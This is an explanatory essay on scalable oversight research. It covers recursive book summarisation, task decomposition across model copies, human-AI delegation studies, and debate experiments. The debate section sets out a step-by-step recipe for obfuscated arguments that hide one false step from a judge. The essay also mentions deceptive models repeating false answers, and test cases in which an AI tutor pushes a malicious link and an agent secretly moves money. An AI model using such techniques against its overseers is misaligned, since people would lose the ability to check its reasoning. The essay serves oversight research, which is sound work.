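### What was lost on the way up

Many of the summaries read like a list of events. Raters complained most often that the model confused characters with each other. In the novel *In an Instant*, for example, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and, as a ghost, watches over her family and her friend Mo. In one summary, which scored 2, Mo dies in the crash, but two paragraphs later she is at a wedding and sends someone over to dance with her mother.

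Other errors began in the lowest-level summaries, where the model saw too little of the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model wrote that he had proposed marriage. In OpenAI's summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play he intends to kill himself, but he tells the poison to go with him "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee", which is easy to misread without the surrounding scenes.

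Such errors are hard to remove because raters judge each summary only against its input. Once a level 0 summary mentions a marriage proposal, a level 1 summary that repeats it counts as accurate, and one that leaves it out may lose marks for missing something important. Wu and colleagues would have preferred raters to judge each summary against the stretch of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something seemed wrong. They chose the simpler method because their models could read so little text at once and because the alternative would have been harder for raters.

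The final summary can also miss what a book is about even when every summary in the tree is a fair account of its input. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. Small signs of growing love or resentment may run through a whole novel, each too minor to belong in the summary of its chapter. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter. Someone who sees only one part would leave such details out.

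The right summary of a novel does not follow from summaries of its two halves in the way that a total count of primes follows from the partial counts. Each summary is a simplification, and people checking it have to decide what matters before they know how the rest of the book goes.

A small test by Wu and colleagues suggests how much detail is lost this way. They took 100 questions about stories and built each summary tree twice, once as usual and once with the question included at every step. The final summary contained the correct answer to 10 questions without this change and 29 with it. The researchers did the marking themselves, and some of the questions seemed to belong to different books, so the exact numbers matter little. But including the question let the model keep details that a general summary would drop. This helps only if somebody knows what to ask, and a person who has read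 only the summary may have no reason to ask about a resentment that was left out.

The tree of summaries makes some errors easier to trace. A person who doubts the summary's account of the marriage proposal can follow it down through the levels to the original passage in a few minutes. In amplification, the finished model would answer without a tree, but Wu and colleagues kept using theirs and never trained a model to go straight from book to summary.

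### Models that read the whole book at once

Summarising a book required recursion in 2021, but by 2025 many models could take in a whole novel at once, so researchers could choose whether to use it. *CourtPressGER* (2025), which turns German court rulings into press releases, uses recursive summaries only when a ruling is too long for the model. *AstroMLab 5* (2025), which summarised 408,590 astrophysics papers, split the papers up even though this multiplied the cost several times, because the models of late 2023 left out important details, especially of methods, when they read a whole paper at once.

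Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared the two approaches on 194 recent novels, using Meta's model Llama 3.1. They had another model break each summary into single facts and measure how far these agreed with the facts in a summary by an expert. They also checked the claims in the summaries of one novel by hand. The results for the larger version of Llama were:

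| Method | Agreement with expert summaries (194 novels) | Correct claims (one novel) | Claims that contradict the novel | Claims not found in the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once | 35.2 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Recursive summaries | 42.2 | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Recursive summaries plus sentences from the book | 45.6 | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Sentences from the book only | 23.5 | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

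The recursive summaries agreed better with the experts, although in the novel checked by hand they contradicted the text more often. The third method gave the model key sentences from the book alongside the summaries at each merge, and it scored best on every measure in the table. This combination is close to what Wu and colleagues had wanted to offer their raters. The sentences alone did badly because they tended to describe one event at length and leave no room for others, so simplifying the text in the summaries helped as well as harmed.

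The comparison is somewhat unfair to whole-book reading. Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens and the novels averaged about 133,000, so the model never saw the endings of the longer ones. The check by hand is also very small. The percentages for the recursive summary could come from as few as 22 claims, six of them false.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, explain why either method can win. They write the share of the ideal score that a system keeps after splitting up a text as a product:

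$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The first factor is the share that the best possible combiner could still achieve with perfect notes on every part. The second is the share of this that the actual combiner keeps with those notes. The third is the share that remains when the model's own notes replace the perfect ones. If the factors are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the system keeps 81 per cent, and reading everything at once is better only if it keeps more than that. For a given way of splitting the text and taking notes, better models can raise the last two factors but not the first.

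In tests of GPT-4o and other 2024 models on texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting the text into parts generally worked at least as well as reading it all at once, including for summaries. It failed on a task that required inferring a character from dialogue, where the evidence was spread across many parts. The tests scored summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary, so swapping two characters' names would barely change the score.

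These results are evidence that the models read long texts badly. They don't show whether understanding each part of a book is enough to understand the whole. A model that reads long texts better will gain more from having the whole book, but splitting the book will still lose information. Models also don't always use a text well when they have it. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The full text usually led to better summaries, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the summaries from memory were often better.

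Supervision depends on whether people can check a summary, as well as on how good it is. A person who hasn't read the book can't check a summary by a model that read it all at once, but can check individual steps in a tree of smaller summaries. None of these later comparisons tested whether people who look at the parts notice when the final summary is wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on other material, such as factual claims and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. Google's model Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident of. Human raters could edit these answers, and they completed the remaining subtasks and reviewed the final answer. With this help, the majority of three raters was right on 64.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 62.5 per cent without it. But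 on the questions that Gemini by itself got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2 per cent without help to 21.8 per cent with it. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans with help, 84.9 per cent compared with 89.7. The study did not isolate the cause, but in the only set of questions with a reported figure, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Raters at the upper levels of the book tree were in a similar position, because a model had written every summary they used to judge the next one.

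## Language models dividing a task among copies of themselves

When a model can do nearly every step of a task, as with the book summaries, people no longer have to do the small pieces themselves. Researchers can give each piece to a separate copy of a model, run even a million copies, and measure how often the combined result is correct. The human trials could never reach that scale. Someone still has to decide how to divide the task, and in the best-known successes the researchers did that themselves.

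### Five problems with a known way to split them

Christiano and colleagues first tried amplification on five toy problems, which include two quite different kinds of splitting. In one problem, the model has to add up a function's values over every string of six binary digits that fits a pattern with some digits left blank. The expert program fills the first blank with 0 and then with 1, asks the model for the total in each case, and adds the two answers. This is the same kind of split as halving the range in the prime count, because the two smaller totals determine the larger one.

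Another problem is to find the first stop on the shortest route between two points in a network. The program gets one candidate answer from the model and a second by either querying the model again or picking a neighbouring point at random. It keeps whichever candidate the model estimates is closer to the destination. This improves on a single guess without breaking the question into smaller ones, and training then teaches the model the improved answer. That is enough for amplification, which needs only a small gain in each round.

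The researchers consulted the expert program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem. It could also look up basic facts, such as whether a link joins two points, without error. Every chain of subquestions therefore ended in something certain, which is not the case when the model cannot answer a subquestion. Errors still built up, because each answer relied on several others being right. When the program used the model's help to answer questions, it was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions that needed one less level of splitting.

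When correct answers are plentiful, splitting a task brings no benefit, and in the experiment, training directly on the answers took about half as much computation per question. Amplification is meant for questions that lack a large supply of correct answers, such as choosing an economic policy, but the experiment included none of these. The researchers also warned that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

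### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) also specified how to split the task, but they tested whether a model could carry out a very large number of steps. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In an earlier test, reasoning models from 2025 that had to write out all the moves in one go did well with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

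Simple arithmetic explains why long tasks fail. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting *n* steps right is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that makes an average of one error in every 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000. Even at one error in every 1,000 steps, its chance of completing the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. To have an even chance, it would have to average no more than one error in 1.5 million moves.

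The arithmetic is the same when the puzzle is split into single moves, but each step is then small enough for several copies to do it and for a program to compare their replies. Each copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move was of the smallest disk, the copy had to make the only legal move of another disk. Otherwise, it had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. The copy replied with its move and the new position. More copies answered the same question until one reply had been given three more times than any other, and the next step started from the position in that reply.

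Suppose a reply wins once it is *k* votes ahead. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree with each other, the wrong reply wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With one error in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, this is about one in a billion. Applying the formula to every move gives these chances of completing the puzzle without a mistake:

| Lead needed to win | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 10 |
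|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% | practically 0 |
| 4 votes | over 99.99% | 98.9% | practically 0 |
| 8 votes | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 97.6% |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. But this works only if each copy does a very small part of the task. A copy that gets one move in ten wrong would get 50 moves in a row right about once in 200 attempts, so collecting enough matching correct replies would take a huge number of attempts.

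The table also assumes that the copies make mistakes independently. To bring the real system closer to this assumption, Meyerson and colleagues discarded every reply that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long reply, the copy misread the position, raised the possibility that "the stacks are not as we think", and ran out of space before it finished answering. The filtering barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

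The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Step 10,241 was the hardest and took 18 votes. The written position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some copies read the first disk on one list as the top one and so made an illegal move. Those copies also wrote the new position in different ways, which split the wrong votes.

If most copies had misread the list in the same way, more voting would only have made the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting has the same limit with human judges like those in Ought's film-review test. If each judge accepted a sound step four times out of five, a sound tree of twenty steps would almost never pass with one judge per step. With voting on each step until one verdict was three votes ahead, it would pass 73 per cent of the time. But voting would not have helped with the claim about the high-school activists, because the same two quotations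 would mislead nearly every judge. Copies of one model are likely to share such mistakes, and a deceptive model could give the same false answer every time.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means finding a plan, from execution, which means following it, and say that they tested only execution. They supplied the strategy that models most often suggest when given none, which is unsurprising for such a famous puzzle. So someone had already found the decomposition, and the experiment tested whether a result can be trusted without a person reading all of it. A person could check any single move in a few seconds, but checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 2,900 hours. A short program could check the moves for this puzzle, but for a question with no such program, the vote would be the only evidence that the steps were right. The researchers ask whether there are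 important problems that can't be split this finely, or for which finding the split would take too much computation.

### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Checking the steps helps show that an answer can be trusted only if the answer came from those steps. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Earlier tests had found that a model may give the same answer even after researchers cut this reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. A model may also follow a hint in the question, such as a user's suggestion that a certain option is right, and then write reasoning that never mentions the hint. Someone who checked every sentence of that reasoning would still not learn that the answer came from the hint.

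Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried to prevent this by separating the steps. They used a model related to Claude 1.3, an early model by the AI company Anthropic, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether two bands, LostAlone and Guster, had the same number of members. The model wrote subquestions, and separate copies answered them without being given the original question. The model then used those answers to answer the original question. In another version, the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in a single pass, with access to the original question and everything it had already written.

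| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one pass | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity of the answer to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity of the answer to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the question contains a misleading cue, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

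Higher sensitivity to inserted mistakes is better here, because it means the answer depends more on the written steps. Having the model write subquestions was enough to make these mistakes affect its answer more. But when the model answered all the subquestions in one pass, misleading cues misled it even more than with an ordinary chain of thought. Separate copies were misled much less, because a copy that never sees a cue can't follow it.

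Answering the subquestions separately lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. It was still more accurate than answering without written reasoning, which scored 79.7 per cent when the model had worked examples to follow. On elementary science questions, though, answering separately scored slightly lower, at 85.7 per cent against 88.0 without written reasoning. A copy that sees only its own subquestion can't be misled by a cue in the original question, but it also lacks any helpful context there. These figures come from a 2023 model, but later systems that isolate their copies face the same trade-off. The three measures of sensitivity also do not show whether a person reading the steps could tell which were wrong.

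### Models that choose the pieces

In that study, the model wrote its own subquestions after seeing examples. Meyerson and colleagues tried something similar in a smaller experiment on multiplication. One copy of GPT-4.1 mini proposed how to split a problem into two simpler ones and how to combine the results. Other copies voted on several such proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 per cent of the products of two six-digit numbers. The researchers didn't give it a method, but schoolbooks contain many ways to split up a multiplication, so this is weak evidence that models can split up an unfamiliar question.

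Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use code written by the model to divide a long text, whereas the book project used a fixed rule to cut the text into passages. A program stores the text and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up, and send questions about the pieces to copies of itself. Because the code can loop, a few lines can send thousands of questions. In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5 mini answered the questions.

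The researchers also tested a version that could write code but not call any copies. This separates the benefit of splitting the work among copies from the benefit of handling the text with code. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no copies | One level of copies | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of program code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
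| Questions that draw on several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling the entries in a long list, then combining the labels | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from handling the text with code. With the 1,000 documents, which were too long for GPT-5 to read directly, code alone brought the score to 88.0, and the copies added only 3.3 points. The copies mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every entry in a list. Code alone can't identify what kind of question an entry is, but it can send each entry to a copy and count the replies. These last two tests were small, with 50 and 20 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

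Using copies can also make answers worse. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the open model Qwen3-Coder, one level of copies raised the score for labelling from 43.5 to 48.0 but lowered the score for program code from 66.0 to 56.0. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reports that overthinking led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers, much longer running times, and much more text.

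*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter form of recursion, in which each copy starts with only its subquestion and returns only its answer. Each copy's work stays short enough to inspect, but the copy that receives an answer has to rely on it without seeing the reasoning behind it.

### Losing the purpose of the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on a wide range of questions, with people doing some of the steps. GPT-5 mini split each question into an average of about nine subtasks. It answered the subtasks it was confident about, passed the rest (about a fifth) to people recruited online, and combined all the replies into a final answer. The comparison covered 122 questions, chosen because the model was unusually unsure of them.

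Delegation raised accuracy on questions that required several separate facts to 55 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for people alone and 30 per cent for the model alone. People could look up each missing fact without having to solve the whole question. On questions about long stories, delegation and the model alone both scored 62.5 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for people alone. The model passed almost none of these subtasks to people, so their checking can't explain the gain.

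On graduate-level science questions, people alone got half right, while delegation produced one correct answer out of 12. On some of them, the model confidently answered every subtask itself and combined the answers into a wrong conclusion, and nothing in the process could catch the error. In some logic puzzles, it translated each person's statement into formal logic but never created a subtask for the hard part, working out which statements could be true together.

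Delegation got all of the questions about deception wrong, though there were fewer than 20. The subtasks show why. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5 mini split this into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, all of which it answered itself.

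Even if a person checked every gardening answer and found it correct, the answers together wouldn't determine whether the tutor was deceptive, so the subtasks were not a decomposition of the question. Someone who sees only a subtask about groundcover can't notice this. The split also needs to be checked, by someone who knows what the original question was for. In Ought's test, the judges of the claim about the banned film could at least compare the subclaims with the claim they were meant to support.

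Despite the failure, it may still be possible to split questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest asking, for each part of a conversation, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. This could miss deception that becomes apparent only over the whole conversation, so they also suggest showing people the full conversation with the suspicious parts highlighted.

Shi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, changed the method so that the model first states the overall objective and then explains how each subtask relates to it. With this help, people's accuracy on questions about bias and fairness rose by more than 30 percentage points, but across all the questions they corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. The study can't isolate the effect of stating the objective, because it used a different model from the earlier study and did not establish that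 raters were randomly assigned to conditions.

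## Physics debates and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The bad splits in the delegation experiments were accidents. Debate has to work in a harder case, where one side picks the pieces to mislead. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI had people hold debates and changed the rules whenever they found a way for the wrong side to win.

People who knew physics stood in for the AI debaters, and the judge knew little physics. One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a worse answer by any means the rules allowed. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, set a target for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, not a small edge that showed up only in averages.

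Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the space the cube took up below the surface. These puzzles depend on concepts that the judges found unfamiliar and confusing, unlike the film reviews in Ought's test.

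The researchers avoided questions that experts could answer only from observation. For example, they gave up on one about slinkies because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could convincingly explain why.

Many judges recruited online paid little attention or reasoned poorly, so the researchers introduced a short test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. By August 2020, judges had five minutes for the last round of a debate, and the researchers were paying trained honest debaters $30 an hour. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to try to beat these debaters.

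### Closing the loopholes

At first the debaters took turns to write whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. This didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, because the dishonest debater could avoid the point. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if some parts of the ice were denser than others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points, so the debate never narrowed to one claim that the judge could check.

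The researchers therefore imposed a structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and could object to the other's claims. The next round was about only one of the disputed claims, and whoever won the last round won the debate. A later rule made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who knows where the error is will regain those points on reaching it, but a dishonest debater who keeps searching a sound argument for errors loses points each time and finds nothing.

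Some dishonest arguments contained only true claims that together gave a false impression. The claim about the banned film in Ought's test was similar, since its subclaims sounded right but didn't support the conclusion. The researchers added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything both sides had just said. The honest debater could pursue that question instead of any single claim.

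Ambiguity was harder to deal with, because a small piece of an argument loses its context and 250 characters leave little room for definitions. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume below the waterline, which pushes water aside) increases, so the water spills over. The ice does take up more room below the waterline once the air has gone, but the ice and air together took up just as much room at the start, so the water doesn't rise. The dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice when challenged on the increase in displacement, and the ice and air together when challenged on the spill.

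The solution was cross-examination. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent made the statement, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater disputes that the water spills over. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

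The researchers could not save a copy of a person, as is easy with an AI system, so they relied partly on good faith, going back to an earlier round if an answer surprised the other side. They also proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question.

The scoring had to change to handle uncertain claims. Suppose a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true. The honest debater says 98 per cent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. Claims like this will turn out to be true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater's estimate will look better. The new rules scored debaters on how accurate their probabilities were, so that a slightly overconfident debater no longer won nearly every time.

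### An argument with one false step

One problem remained after all these changes. Barnes found an early example while arguing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But according to Bernoulli's principle, a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to mean that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water should squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake, even though she had written it herself.

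A judge might still have preferred the argument about perpetual motion. But the researchers wanted the debate to lead to one small claim that the judge could check, because weighing two whole arguments against each other is very hard in a field the judge doesn't know. To lead the debate to that claim, the honest debater has to know where the error is.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described a general way to create this situation. They called the result an obfuscated argument: a long argument for a false claim in which neither debater can locate the false step. The recipe for the dishonest debater is roughly this:

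1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really help your case, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, and support each of these two claims in the same way.

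After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false but plausible assumptions. With enough of those, a debater can easily argue for almost anything.

A small example in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is equally likely to be true or false, as far as either debater can tell. She then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F* (written *A* ⇒ *F*). In logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, Alice's second claim is false if *A* is true, and her first is false if it isn't. Bob, the honest debater, knows that one of the claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing whether *A* is true.

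Alice now splits both claims again. To support *A*, she picks another fifty-fifty statement, *B*, and claims *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. To support *A* ⇒ *F*, she picks a third statement, *C*, and does the same. That gives her four steps:

| If in fact | *B* ⇒ *A* | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is true and *C* is true | true | true | **false** | true |
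| *A* is true and *C* is false | true | true | true | **false** |
| *A* is false and *B* is true | **false** | true | true | true |
| *A* is false and *B* is false | true | **false** | true | true |

If *A*, *B* and *C* are unrelated, the four cases are equally likely, so Bob can say only that each step has a 25 per cent chance of being false. The new claims have their odd form so that splitting a true claim always gives two true claims, while splitting a false one gives one true and one false. The argument therefore contains exactly one false step, however often Alice repeats the process.

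Each level of splitting doubles the number of steps. After 20 levels, one of 1,048,576 steps is false, and checking 1,000 of them at random would find it about once in a thousand tries. A debate is even less likely to find it because it follows a single path. Bob would have to guess which half contains the false step and be right 20 times in a row, which would happen about once in a million debates. He found the false step in the earlier prime-counting debate after seven halvings because he knew the true counts and could always tell which half was wrong.

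Large numbers can also make it hard for a debater to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Barnes and colleagues imagined debaters who know the total for some enormous range but can count exactly only over short stretches and must estimate the rest. Suppose Alice claims a total that is too high by eight. Each time she splits the range, she starts from the estimates for the two halves and adjusts them equally until they add up to her claim. The excess in each half is soon too small to detect given the uncertainty of the estimates. Her opponent, Bob, has to guess which half to dispute, and the half he picks contains only about half of the remaining errors. After 20 halvings, the chance that he has reached a stretch with a wrong count is about one in 130,000.

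### How strong the evidence is

Any sensible judge would be suspicious of a debater who relied on (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*, but Barnes and Christiano worried that people could do much the same in ordinary language. They drew up argument trees of this kind for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, nobody could easily tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the only way to find it seemed to be to check every claim. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could build such a tree for every physics question the two had been studying.

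The evidence for this is thin. *Debate update* does not report how many debates the team ran or how often the honest side won. A reader asked whether anyone had shown the trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. The answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that even "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. She and her colleagues had written several of these arguments, reviewed them, and concluded that with practice people could probably produce them in general. This made her pessimistic about debate, but she didn't think they had shown it firmly enough that others should necessarily believe it.

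Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed new debate rules in response to the problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, they go further, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the physics debates and inferring that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The case of the pipes supports the claim that it emerged naturally, since Barnes ran into the problem before anyone had written down the recipe. But a few arguments by a few people can't show how common obfuscation would be. The honest debaters may also have missed sturdier arguments that rested on several independent lines of evidence. On the other hand, AI systems might be much better than people at writing obfuscated arguments, so even a large trial in which people failed to write them would not be very reassuring.

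### Why an honest argument looks the same

A judge who could recognise obfuscated arguments could reject them. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to explain why recognising them is difficult. Nobody is known to have found those primes, but quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Bob says it does, because it fails a primality test. To show that the test works, he argues that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is correct. Alice says RSA-2048 has no other prime factors. She picks a number *X* and claims that there are none below *X* and none above it. At least one of her claims must be false, but if Bob could reliably say which, he could find the factors. He can only reply that there must be an error somewhere,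 and Alice can say the same about his proof.

Barnes and Christiano use this example only as a simple illustration and do not think it would make debate fail in practice. Bob's proof is fairly short, and he could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for his proof, while his failure to find the factors would be little evidence that her argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano add that some incorrect mathematical proofs have convinced experts for years.

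In the physics debates, honest arguments and obfuscated ones were harder to tell apart. The judge would see a long argument that one debater said was probably free of errors and the other said probably contained one. Every step the judge checked in an honest argument would be right, but so would almost every step in an obfuscated argument.

Honest arguments were also long and complicated. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of the trees of claims for two honest arguments, and each tree had about 30 claims before it was half filled in. The two sides gave the smallest claims very similar probabilities, with the largest gap between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single physics claim, which is hard for someone who has failed an easy physics question. As with obfuscated arguments, a mistake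 in any one of many claims could make the whole argument fail.

Honest debaters often have to give arguments that aren't their real reasons for believing an answer, so giving such an argument isn't a reliable sign of dishonesty. An expert may reach an answer through shortcuts and instinct, then have to replace these with steps that a layperson can follow. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts are justified in being 90 per cent sure of an answer much more often than they can write an argument that shows it is 90 per cent likely and that a layperson could check at every step.

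Part of the reason is that expert concepts make arguments much shorter. "Energy is conserved, so the water squirts equally far from both pipes" is a short argument for a physicist, but someone who has never used the idea needs to know what counts as energy here and why none of it is lost. Other shortcuts are rules of thumb, which debate handles badly. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who has found, over many physics problems, that thinking about energy gives the right answer more often than adding up the forces.

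An expert who knows the answer in this way can still fail to find the error in an opponent's argument. The argument divides the problem differently than the expert's concepts do, so knowing the final answer doesn't help the expert check the individual steps. There may well be a tree of human-checkable steps for the right answer, but the debaters may not be familiar with it.

### What debaters with limited computing power can show

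The PSPACE theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. So did a stronger result by Barnes and colleagues, which showed that adding cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof can be exponentially long. For a question of 100 symbols, the proof could have 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. These results suggested that an answer needed only an argument whose every step a person could understand, however long the argument was.

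The researchers hoped that a real AI system, despite its limited computing power, would have clever ways to represent a huge argument and could unpack whichever small part was in dispute. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called that hope overly optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

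The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin hands Arthur a proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and accepting a small chance of error. Arthur has to read the proof, so its length can grow only polynomially with the length of the question. If it grew with the cube of the question's length, a question of 100 symbols could have a proof of a million steps. The judge in a debate would still see only a small part of the proof, but the debaters would have to handle all of it.

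Although that is far fewer than 10³⁰ steps, Barnes and Christiano think debate may still let people verify arguments too big for them to understand unaided, as long as the arguments are small compared with the computation used to train the model. A longer argument could be trustworthy if its conclusion would be false only when many of its steps were. For example, if a false conclusion always required at least 1 per cent of the steps to be false, checking 300 steps at random would find a false step 95 per cent of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or this robust.

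Amplification can fail in the same way without anyone being dishonest. According to a short reply in the comments on *Debate update*, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can only guess at. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. They keep dividing the range of possible factors into smaller parts and ask a copy of the model whether each part contains a prime factor. The best guess for any small part is that it doesn't, and this is wrong for at most two parts. But together, the answers wrongly imply that RSA-2048 is prime.

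Someone looking at a few branches of this tree would find nothing wrong. To reliably tell it apart from a good tree with a correct answer, they would have to expand the whole tree. This problem could not arise in the toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used to test amplification, but it might when people choose their own subquestions.

### Two proposed replies

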